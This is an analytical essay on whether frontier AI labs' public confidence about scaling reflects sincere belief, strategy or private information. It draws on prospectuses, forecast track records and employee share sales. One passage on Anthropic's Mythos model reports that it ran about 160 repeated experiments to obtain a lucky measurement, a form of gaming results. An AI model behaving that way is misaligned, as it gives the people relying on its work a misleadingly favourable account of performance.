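Chip suppliers that invest in their customers can have less at stake than the amount they invest, because the customers may spend the money on their chips. Alongside its IPO, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Most of these companies make or design chips, and several sell computing power to Anthropic. Suppose a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a lab, the lab spends all of it on that company's chips, and the chips cost $400 million to make. The chipmaker gets its $1 billion back and keeps the shares, which have really cost it $400 million,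 so it would break even if they lost 60% of their value.

That holds only if the lab wouldn't have bought the chips anyway. To the extent it holds, a supplier's $1 billion is weaker evidence of confidence than $1 billion from a pension fund. The supplier also stands to lose heavily if AI disappoints. The International Monetary Fund, quoted by Yeni Şafak, warns of a "triple whammy" in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and promised revenue never arrives. This exposure gives the supplier even more reason to keep others optimistic.

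Lenders judge the same company differently, because they don't share in its success and care only whether it can repay them. thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. That rating is compatible with shareholders' enthusiasm, since a company can have a good chance of becoming enormously valuable and still have an uncomfortable chance of defaulting.

Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, sceptics have also been able to bet against its shares, much as Google's employees could bet against their company's goals. Before then, someone who thought a frontier lab was overvalued could do little except decline to invest. The share price is therefore a better guide to what investors think than a private valuation, which mostly reflects the views of people who chose to buy. But it depends on Anthropic's expected profits, so it could fall because of competition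 even if AI kept improving.

### November 2024

News reports in November 2024 put unusual pressure on the labs' public confidence in scaling. The Information described doubts inside OpenAI about further progress after Orion, an unreleased model, failed to meet expectations. Days later, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that several leading companies were getting diminishing returns from scaling.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Time, "we haven't seen any signs of deviations from scaling laws." OpenAI declined to comment, but Altman posted that "there is no wall". Amodei was more careful on a podcast that month. He said he had seen critics declare scaling over often enough to believe that it would "probably" continue. He also said that if Anthropic couldn't produce more powerful models, "we've failed deeply as a company".

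Ilya Sutskever, who had been one of the strongest advocates of scaling as OpenAI's chief scientist, now said that the gains from bigger models had levelled off. He told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling, and "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again". In June he had launched a company, Safe Superintelligence, with much less money and compute than its rivals. Time pointed out that a breakdown in scaling would help him compete. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, also noted that he had reason to promote scaling when OpenAI needed to raise money, but now had to convince investors that he could win with fewer resources.

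Later events supported both sides. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and Altman warned that it wouldn't do especially well on benchmarks. A much larger pre-training run had evidently improved the model less than people at OpenAI had hoped. But in December 2024, five weeks after his post, OpenAI had announced o3, which used far more reinforcement learning than o1 and scored much higher in mathematics and coding. Progress continued because labs found other ways to use compute. Narayanan and colleagues had called it premature to declare the scaling of bigger models dead, and they had expected rapid short-term gains from letting models work longer on each answer. Both judgments held up well.

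The denials were also narrower than they sounded. Anthropic's statement was about scaling laws, which predict a model's loss, while the reports about Orion were about how capable the model was. The loss could have fallen as predicted even if the model disappointed its users, so Anthropic's spokesperson and The Information's sources could all have been right.

Strategic optimism easily explains the contrast between doubts inside OpenAI and chief executive Sam Altman's blunt public denial. It can also explain Sutskever's statements, if he either overstated his confidence while at OpenAI or overstated his doubts afterwards. But private information explains Altman's post just as well, since he presumably knew how o3 was progressing when he wrote it. The post shouldn't have changed a reader's view much. If, to use invented figures, a chief executive would say "there is no wall" 90% of the time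 when progress is continuing and 75% of the time when it has stalled, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that progress was continuing should then move to about 55%.

Motivated belief explains Sutskever's view at least as well as strategy does. He had spent months planning a company that could succeed only if bigger budgets weren't decisive, and he might have sincerely come to believe that they weren't. His financial interests hadn't simply reversed, since he still had a stake in OpenAI, according to his later testimony. He repeated his view on the Dwarkesh Podcast a year later, when his company had raised billions of dollars, though still far less than its rivals.

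Self-selection explains Sutskever less well than the others, because it doesn't predict that a believer will change his mind. Amodei had backed scaling for years against people who said it would fail, so one more round of bad reports was unlikely to shake him. Sutskever may have changed his mind because the evidence changed. GPT-4.5 suggests he was right about pre-training, and he may have founded a company with a different approach because he had already started to doubt the old one.

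Narayanan and colleagues offer more mundane reasons for the sudden change of mood. The next generation of models was overdue, and once one company had admitted to problems, others found it easier to do the same. The success of o1 also let companies concede that bigger models were disappointing while claiming to have something better. This is strategic in a way, but it implies that companies will admit bad news once they have good news to go with it. There is therefore most reason to doubt a lab's confidence when it has no alternative to offer.

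### Comparing what people tell different audiences

Stock analysts have a similar conflict of interest. In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014), Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar found a way to separate strategic from sincere optimism among them. Their method uses the fact that analysts publish both a recommendation to buy, hold or sell a company's shares and a forecast of its earnings.

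Small investors tend to follow analysts' recommendations literally, while professional investors look more closely at their earnings forecasts. A company's managers like analysts to recommend its shares, but they don't want an earnings forecast so high that the company will miss it. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic should therefore err on the high side in both the recommendation and the forecast. An analyst who is trying to please managers and attract small investors will recommend the shares strongly but keep the earnings forecast modest.

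Suppose two analysts both urge investors to buy a company that most of their colleagues rate as a hold, and the average forecast is earnings of $1.00 a share. The analyst who forecasts $1.10 probably believes in the company. If the other forecasts $0.97, her recommendation is hard to explain unless it serves some other purpose.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that strategic distortion was widespread and related to conflicts of interest, such as working for a bank that had handled the company's share sales. Their method doesn't require knowing what an analyst privately thinks or waiting to see who was right about the shares, and both are serious obstacles when the subject is scaling.

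Using it on a frontier lab requires statements on the same subject to two audiences, at least one of which can punish exaggeration. Nothing suitable was public until Anthropic published its prospectus in late October 2026. An American prospectus carries unusual legal risk because, under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The law gives many company forecasts some protection from lawsuits, but not those made in an IPO.

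The threat of liability deters strategic optimism much more than motivated belief. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, although a company can still be liable if it omits facts and the omission makes the opinion misleading. An executive who has persuaded himself that a forecast is right can therefore put it in a prospectus with a fairly clear conscience and a reasonable legal defence.

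Anthropic was cautious about revenue in its prospectus. "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates," it wrote, as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. It added that growth could slow faster than it anticipated. Amodei had already expressed similar caution to interviewers, warning that buying too much compute could bankrupt the company. The similarity between his public statements about revenue and what Anthropic later told investors counts against strategic optimism.

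The warnings aren't very informative. Jay Ritter, an expert on IPOs, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose long lists of risks before going public (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A company can be sued for omitting a risk but is unlikely to be sued for listing one that never materialises, so lawyers have good reason to list as many as they can. Because nearly every company would print such a warning, its likelihood ratio is close to one, as is that of a chief executive's cheerful post. Comparing an interview with the risk section alone would therefore make almost any executive look two-faced.

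Ambitious claims that a company repeats despite the legal risk are more informative. Anthropic kept some of these in its prospectus. It described Claude as having "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history", a claim about the past that investors could try to disprove. More importantly for scaling, thezvi reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That is among the boldest things lab leaders say in interviews, and repeating it in a prospectus despite the legal risk suggests they don't say it only to impress people.

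This suggests that Anthropic's leaders broadly believe what they say about the technology, but the test is weaker than the one for analysts. Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared numbers from many analysts about many companies. Here there is only one company, and nobody asked it the same question in both settings. The published accounts of the prospectus include no forecast comparable to the 90% one that Amodei gave Patel. A prospectus is also meant to sell shares, and buyers of AI shares want to hear about self-improving AI.

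Securities law restricts what a company can say publicly while it prepares to sell shares. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing in June in a few sentences that didn't mention AI progress. Interviews given after that date may be cautious because of legal review, so the fairest comparison uses earlier ones, such as Amodei's conversation with Patel.

OpenAI's prospectus isn't public yet, but once it is, readers can compare it with Altman's 2025 view that investment in AI needn't stop growing exponentially any time soon. A general warning that investment might stop wouldn't contradict him, since such warnings are standard. But if the prospectus showed that OpenAI was planning its own spending around slower gains from compute, the company would resemble an analyst who recommends a stock while issuing a cautious earnings forecast of $0.97 a share.

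## Private information: what insiders know and how their forecasts have fared

When Sam Altman denied in November 2024 that scaling had hit a wall, he may have been relying on private information about o3. If insiders are generally confident because they have evidence that outsiders lack, their forecasts should be more accurate than those of outsiders.

### What insiders see first

An employee of a frontier lab can use models before the company releases them and see how they perform when colleagues rely on them for real work. She may see the small training runs that labs use to predict how a much larger run will go. She also hears about failed runs, which companies seldom announce.

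In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck tried to estimate how useful inside information is. He asked how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see before he'd prefer it to a job at a frontier lab, judging only by what he would learn. His answer was 2.5 months, and the lab employees he asked tended to agree. But he often hears industry rumours and talks to lab staff, so most outsiders are further behind than he is. He was also considering what would help make AI safe, and the knowledge he values most for that purpose, such as how labs train a model's character, is little use for predicting whether scaling will continue.

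Some of his other examples do concern scaling. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. Private information can also be disappointing. He thinks OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps wouldn't produce enormous gains by itself.

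Insiders' knowledge also has gaps. Labs keep some projects secret from their own staff, and employees learn about competitors mostly through rumour. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who built it, according to Buck. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was much better than employees of American labs seem to have expected.

### How far ahead insiders are

The length of the lead depends on what outsiders are waiting for. In the table, the figures for GPT-4 and o1 are Buck's.

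| Model | What insiders had | What outsiders got | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | A model that had finished pre-training | Public release in March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | An early form of the method by November 2023 | Public release in September 2024 | 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use from 24 February 2026 | Test results on 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Enough evidence by 7 August 2026 to slow its release | First customers from 3 September 2026 | At least 4 weeks |

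Buck thinks competition has shortened the lead, because a lab can no longer risk leaving its best model unreleased for seven months. He expects the lead to grow again if one company pulls far enough ahead to stop worrying about its rivals. The six-week lead for Mythos understates insiders' advantage in one way, since Anthropic published the test results but let only selected partners use the model.

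On 7 August, while OpenAI was still assessing Astra, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) broke the news that something unusual was coming. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, explained that further tests had convinced the company that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). OpenAI's staff therefore had, for at least four weeks, the best evidence anywhere on whether that run had succeeded.

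A few outsiders also get early access to models. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* notes that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its launch. Anthropic let two research organisations, METR and Epoch AI, test Mythos before announcing it. Such testers see part of what insiders see without necessarily owning shares, so comparing their forecasts with those of lab employees would help separate the effect of knowledge from that of money.

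Methods can stay secret for longer than models do. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models, which anyone can download and study, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This estimate covers how long rivals take to catch up with a released model, but not how long insiders know about it before release. The two delays can add up. For example, OpenAI had an early form of o1's method by November 2023, and a comparable open model, DeepSeek R1, didn't appear until about 14 months later, in January 2025.

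The four-month figure may also be too low. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers of open models also train on the output of closed ones, as Buck points out, so they can match a closed model's scores before they understand how its makers achieved them.

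### When a few months matter to a three-year forecast

A lead of a few months sounds too short to affect a forecast about 2029. Suppose that AI abilities follow a trend that everyone knows, with random surprises each month. The surprises accumulate, so the typical error of a forecast grows with the square root of the time it covers. An insider who has already seen the first m months of a forecast covering T months then has an advantage of

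insider's error / outsider's error = √(1 − m/T)

The table shows how much the error falls with each of three leads: the six weeks for Mythos, Buck's 2.5 months and the ten months for o1.

| Insider's lead | Three-month forecast | One-year forecast | Three-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 29% | 6% | 2% |
| 2.5 months | 59% | 11% | 4% |
| 10 months | 100% | 59% | 15% |

On these assumptions, an insider should be much better at predicting next quarter's models and barely better at predicting those of 2029.

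The assumption that everyone knows the trend is weak, because a single recent result can show that the trend has changed. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index and compared how fast the company's best models had improved before and after a chosen date. The later rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the date. If the faster rate lasted, three years of progress at the old rate would take 19 months at the lower figure and just over eight at the higher. An employee who saw this coming in February, with a six-week lead, could reasonably have shortened a three-year forecast by more than a year.

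She could also have been badly wrong. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos accurately, the result depended on which ones Anthropic included, and the company said it didn't know whether the faster pace would continue.

Outsiders learned about the acceleration in April, but not what caused it. Anthropic attributes it to particular advances by human researchers and says it can't publish the details, although it gave some outside reviewers more information. The cause matters a great deal to a three-year forecast, because a one-time trick would improve only the next model, while a method that improves with more compute could sustain the faster pace. The details an outsider would need to determine which happened have stayed secret for much longer than six weeks.

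Large changes like this are uncommon. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each, one lab jumps ahead with a new approach, and the others then copy it. Suppose a new era begins every three years and the leading lab knows ten months in advance, as OpenAI did with o1. Only that lab's staff would hold a secret this important, and only a little over a quarter of the time. A listener at a conference can't tell whether a confident speaker from a lab is in that position.

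Insiders' first impressions are sometimes wrong. During Mythos's first weeks of internal use, people at Anthropic claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company investigated, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than claimed or different in kind. It investigated only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that discussing the question would have lowered those numbers.

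After using Mythos every day, the company concluded that the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In one case, after speeding up a program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. An outsider who saw only the leap in benchmark scores could easily have been more impressed than the people using the model.

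Because private information can be encouraging or discouraging, it can't by itself explain why lab leaders are so consistently more optimistic than outsiders. Suppose outsiders give a claim a 50% chance, and a lab is about to run an experiment that would move its staff to 70% if it went well and 30% if it went badly. If 50% was a sensible estimate, the two results are equally likely, and the staff should end up below the outsiders as often as above them. The public may hear only from the 70% group, since employees with bad results have reasons to keep quiet. If that doesn't explain the gap, either the leaders are too hopeful or the outsiders have been too pessimistic, and past forecasts can help show which.

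### What lab leaders predicted

Most of the quotations below come from jessicata, in *2025 in AI predictions*. (The name belongs to Jessica Taylor, who wrote *The AI Timelines Scam*, so the collector has a known view of short timelines.)

| Forecaster | Exact words | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, who runs xAI, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
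| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "three to six months—where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" code | March 2026 | Apparently not reached, though he said "may" |
| Musk, 2025, on AI smarter than any human at anything | "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Open |
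| Anthropic, 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, 2025, on AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | "quite likely to get in the next 2-3 years" | 2027–2028 | Open |
| Sam Altman, 2025 | "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 | Open, but a colleague thinks it has happened |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, 2025, on AI that can invent theories like Einstein's | "probably like 3-5 years away" | 2028–2030 | Open |

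Amodei's forecast about code, made at the Council on Foreign Relations, is the most useful of these because it included a number and its deadline arrived quickly. A caption in Fortune (2025) changed his hedged remark about the following year into a claim that AI "will" be writing all code, so some of the confidence that readers attribute to insiders comes from the press.

He didn't specify whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interpreted the forecast charitably, as applying only to Anthropic. A little over seven months after the forecast, AI was writing roughly half the code that the company merged into its shared software. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting single-use scripts would bring the company's total closer to 90%, but few people would have understood the forecast to include them.

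Amodei nevertheless told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant all the company's code, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams. An Anthropic employee also claimed at a conference that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, which Redwood Research believes was simply false. Insiders have the greatest advantage over outsiders on questions like these, about the present state of their own company, but that access evidently doesn't guarantee accurate reports.

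In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May. Nobody outside the company has checked that figure, and Anthropic would presumably have said 90% if it could. So the share was probably still below the 90% Amodei had forecast, 14 months after he said it would take at most six. He was right that the share would rise, and it had grown from about half in roughly seven months. Redwood Research, his critic, had guessed that reaching 90% would take nine to 15 months, a range that ended in June 2026, so it may also have been slightly too optimistic.

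Other people graded the same forecast differently. Taylor marked it false in the relevant sense, and when The Information asked Claude to grade it, the answer was F. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a technology blogger returned to the forecast after a year, expecting to laugh at it. He decided that AI might well be writing 90% of all lines of code, but he still found Amodei's remark too facile. AI makes it easy to produce code of little value, so its share of the lines can grow much faster than the amount of useful software. Redwood Research guesses that engineers whose AI writes 90% of their code are less than twice as productive.

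One miss is weak evidence of bias. Redwood Research reads the forecast as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months, and a calibrated forecaster would miss about 35% of such predictions. Suppose an overconfident forecaster would miss 60% of them, or about 1.7 times as many. A listener who thought the forecaster equally likely to be calibrated or overconfident should, after one miss, raise the probability of overconfidence from 50% to about 63%.

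People may never agree on whether the forecasts about general intelligence came true. Axios reported that when OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the company made the more cautious claim that the model meaningfully approximates AGI. LEAP has its panel decide what qualifies, but if OpenAI can choose its own definition after the fact, Altman's forecast can hardly turn out to be wrong.

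Anthropic described what it was forecasting, which makes the forecast easier to judge. Its "powerful AI" must match Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines and work through complex tasks that take hours, days or even weeks. In the April survey about Mythos, Anthropic's staff listed managing ambiguous week-long tasks among the model's main weaknesses. Newer models have come out since, and the forecast's deadline is still a few months away.

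### How outside forecasters did

People without a stake in the labs have made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, organised in 2021. Professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Progress was much faster than they predicted. In a follow-up contest, their forecasts were again too low, and those of AI experts were even lower.

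The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament repeated the exercise in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. Four of its questions about AI have now been settled, three on benchmarks and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. They were most surprised by the Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Experts had given that result a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%.

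These forecasters expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Their low AI forecasts therefore seem to reflect something they misunderstood about AI, rather than pessimism about technology in general. However, the four AI results aren't four separate mistakes, because better language models contributed to all of them. Across all 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual members of both groups failed to beat a formula that extended the existing trend.

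LEAP has already produced a similar miss. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The model reached the 2030 forecast about five years early. But the set had just 15 problems, according to a comment on the report. GPT-5.2 solved five, earlier models had solved three between them, and a score of 14% would have meant solving two. The questions also change over time, and later sets could be harder.

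Another group did much better. The newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people around the end of 2024 to forecast the following year, and Epoch AI compared their answers with what happened.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the experts' level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
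| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, slightly high on one and too low on two. Revenue was the big surprise. The survey gave people an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct one would have produced only $19.2 billion.

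Half of the survey's respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and most had some experience in AI. They shared the labs' general outlook, but most presumably had no access to unreleased models. If self-selection explains insiders' confidence, insiders should forecast no better than outsiders who already shared their beliefs. The survey shows how well such outsiders can forecast, and they didn't need much inside information to predict benchmark results a year ahead. The comparison is incomplete because nobody seems to have asked a separate group of lab employees the same questions.

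Accurate benchmark forecasts are also weak evidence of who is right in the long run. Among the 421, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was likewise almost unrelated to beliefs about risks over the rest of the century.

### Whose mistake is the gap?

As with the AGI researchers' old predictions, a gap between insiders' and outsiders' dates can come from errors on both sides, and the two groups' records suggest that it does. Outside panels repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores, which makes their later dates for AGI less reassuring. In their two clearest failures, lab leaders predicted dates that were too early. But the panels mostly forecast test scores, while the leaders mostly forecast sweeping changes in what AI can do. An outsider could underestimate a mathematics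 score and still be right that AI won't soon do most people's jobs, if good scores are a poor guide to useful work.

The leaders' failures are also a handful of famous statements, and people remember bold predictions that fail more than quiet ones that come true. Of the 11 forecasts that Taylor graded for 2025, eight overestimated AI and only one underestimated it. She warns that this probably reflects who makes notable predictions. Among those who overestimated AI, only Musk and Amodei were running frontier labs.

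No public scorecard seems to cover insiders systematically. The closest is the State of AI Report, an annual review by the technology investor Nathan Benaich, which has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether that 48% hit rate is good depends on the probability each forecast implied. Testing the forecasts for bias would also require knowing whether the misses predicted progress that was too fast or too slow. *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* describes early work on software that could score many people's forecasts automatically. One reader recommended choosing the subjects more or less at random, and admitted that he would otherwise pick someone he disagreed with and expected to score badly.

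LEAP put the same questions to industry employees and other experts, so it could provide a fairer test without new software. As more of those questions are settled, the Forecasting Research Institute could publish how often each group overestimated or underestimated the pace of progress, with separate figures for the 20 people at the leading companies.

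## Costly actions: share sales, resignations and calls to slow down

Nobody can check a forecast about 2030 until about then, but insiders are already choosing whether to sell shares, resign, or sign letters about the risks of their own work. Some of these choices would be expensive for someone who didn't believe their own public statements, so they offer some evidence of what insiders believe.

### Why an action can say more than a statement

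A chief executive loses little by posting that scaling has not hit a wall, so he might post it almost as readily if progress had stalled. A costly action is one that would lose a person money or standing if their stated belief were false. Suppose a rival offers a researcher $10 million in cash, and she refuses it to keep unvested shares that will be worth more than the cash only if scaling continues. Suppose also, for illustration, that 30% of people who believe in scaling would refuse the cash, but only 5% of those who privately doubt it would. Her refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which should raise a listener's confidence that she believes in scaling from 50% to 86%.

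The same listener would learn much less if the insider took the cash. Since 70% of believers and 95% of doubters would take it, the listener's estimate of the chance that the insider is a believer should fall only from 50% to 42%.

An action is weak evidence of a belief if someone who doubted that belief could do the same without losing much. An employee may keep her shares only because the company won't let her sell them. An action may also involve a sum too small to matter to the person, bring other benefits such as a lower tax bill or publicity, or leave the loss to someone else, as when a fund manager invests clients' money.

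Even a strong signal shows only what a person believes. The securitisation managers who bought homes before 2008 lost heavily because they sincerely misjudged the housing market. Costly actions are therefore evidence against strategic optimism, but they don't distinguish inside knowledge from judgement biased by owning shares, because either would lead someone to take the same risks.

### OpenAI's October 2025 share sale

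Staff of a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, so companies arrange tender offers, in which approved buyers buy shares at a set price. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors at a $500 billion valuation, according to Ghaffary's (2025) Bloomberg article, *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*. OpenAI had authorised sales of $10.3 billion, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation*, so employees sold about 64% of the authorised amount. More than 600 people sold shares, and roughly 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint as *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*.

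The amounts sold and unsold don't establish whether employees were confident in the business. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the $3.7 billion left unsold could mean they were, but one could as easily argue that selling $6.6 billion of shares in a fast-growing company shows doubt.

The 75 people at the cap together sold about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, and may have wanted to sell much more. The other sellers averaged at most $8.3 million. The $10.3 billion was also the amount OpenAI allowed people to sell, and they could have owned far more. Greg Brockman, the company's president, testified in court that his equity alone was worth about $30 billion. The figures therefore don't show whether employees kept 36% of their shares or some other fraction.

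OpenAI made employees wait two years before selling, so many who joined after ChatGPT's launch had their first chance to turn shares into cash. An employee who has waited two years to buy a house will probably sell some shares whatever she thinks of scaling. Other employees put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give the donor a tax deduction that year. A count of sales would leave out these donations and make the donors look as if they had kept the shares out of confidence in scaling.

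### How many shares a believer should keep

Selling can make sense even for an employee who expects the shares to do extremely well. Economists have a standard rule for how much of a person's wealth to put into one risky investment:

share of wealth = expected excess return / (risk aversion × volatility²)

The excess return is how much more the investment is expected to earn each year than a safe one. Volatility is the standard deviation of its yearly returns, and risk aversion is a number that is higher for more cautious people. With a volatility of 60% and a risk aversion of 2, the denominator is 2 × 0.6², or 0.72. An employee who expects an excess return of 30% should therefore keep 0.30 / 0.72, or about 42%, of her wealth in the company.

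| Share of wealth in the company | Expected excess return that would justify it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7% a year |
| 42% | 30% a year |
| 67% | 48% a year |
| 95% | 68% a year |

Suppose she has $10 million, $9.5 million of it in the company's shares. By this rule she should sell $5.3 million of the shares, even though she expects them to return far more than most investments. Keeping them all makes sense only if she expects an excess return of about 68% a year, which would multiply her money almost fivefold in three years.

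The $30 million cap on sales can make employees seem more optimistic than they are. An employee with $100 million in shares and $5 million elsewhere who sells the maximum still has 67% of her wealth in OpenAI, ignoring tax. Someone who applied the rule to her holdings would conclude that she expects an excess return of 48%. But if she expected only 5%, she would want to keep about $7 million of shares, and the cap would still leave her with $70 million.

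How much stock an employee should keep depends on her risk aversion as much as on her forecast. Under the rule, a colleague with the same 30% forecast but a risk aversion of 4 should keep only 21% of her wealth in the company. The rule leaves out taxes, which can make it worth delaying a sale. It also leaves out future pay. An employee's job and unvested shares depend on the same company, so she has reason to keep even fewer of the shares she can sell.

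An employee who could sell freely but kept nearly all her shares would provide better evidence. She would have to be unusually confident, unusually fond of risk or inattentive. The published totals don't show how many employees did this.

### Later sales and a possible experiment

OpenAI spent about $7 billion of its own money on shares from current and former employees in August 2026, at its existing valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg and CNBC reporting relayed in Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. A company that buys its own shares can seem confident that they are cheap. But insiders were on both sides of this deal. If the purchase showed that OpenAI's leaders were confident, the sales should equally show that its staff had doubts. More probably, the staff wanted cash and the company wanted to keep them happy while its IPO was uncertain.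 (By December, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation 47% higher, so the sellers had done badly, at least on paper.)

Many Anthropic employees turned down a chance to sell their shares. Smalera (2026), writing for Augment, a marketplace for private companies' shares, reports that Anthropic offered its staff a $6 billion share sale at a $350 billion valuation in April 2026. Within days of the sale closing, the company disclosed that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. By May, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

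Some of the staff who declined probably knew before outsiders did that revenue was growing quickly. If so, they used private information well, but it concerned sales in the next few months and is weak evidence about whether scaling will continue for years. Augment also benefits from excitement about private shares, and Smalera doesn't say how many employees declined.

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), which includes a description of tenders as "just a release valve for liquidity". That seems more accurate than treating tenders as evidence of what staff think about the company's future.

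The sales could still help to measure motivated belief, because employees had to wait two years after receiving stock before they could sell it. Fortune (2024) describes the same condition in an earlier sale, in which about 400 current and former OpenAI employees could sell up to $1.6 billion of shares to SoftBank. An employee who received her stock units 25 months before that sale could take part, while a colleague who received hers 23 months before it could not, though the two would probably be similar in other ways. If someone had asked both groups for forecasts before and after the sale, and confidence had fallen only among those allowed to sell, the most likely explanation would be that owning the shares had raised their confidence. The comparison should include everyone who was allowed to sell, since those who chose to sell may already have been less confident.

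### Resignations

When a researcher resigns and gives up her shares, it is the closest thing to an experiment that removes the stake and leaves the self-selection in place, although people choose when and why to leave. If her confidence in scaling lasts, her shares probably weren't the cause of it. (Field and colleagues interviewed four former frontier lab employees, too few for a useful comparison.)

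Many people who resign still have a financial stake in the company, because employees normally keep their vested shares. Leaving is also less of a financial sacrifice for someone who is already rich. Sherwood News points out that several prominent people who left OpenAI in 2024 had been there since at least 2022, when it was worth about $20 billion, and could sell some of their shares in February 2024 at a valuation of $86 billion. They would also have had no trouble finding another well-paid job or raising money to start a company.

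Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, took a bigger risk. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, with $2 million at stake according to Sobat's introduction to a 2026 podcast.

He seems to have kept his equity. After Vox reported on the exit agreements, Altman said that OpenAI had never used the provision and that he hadn't known about it, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. The company then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed.

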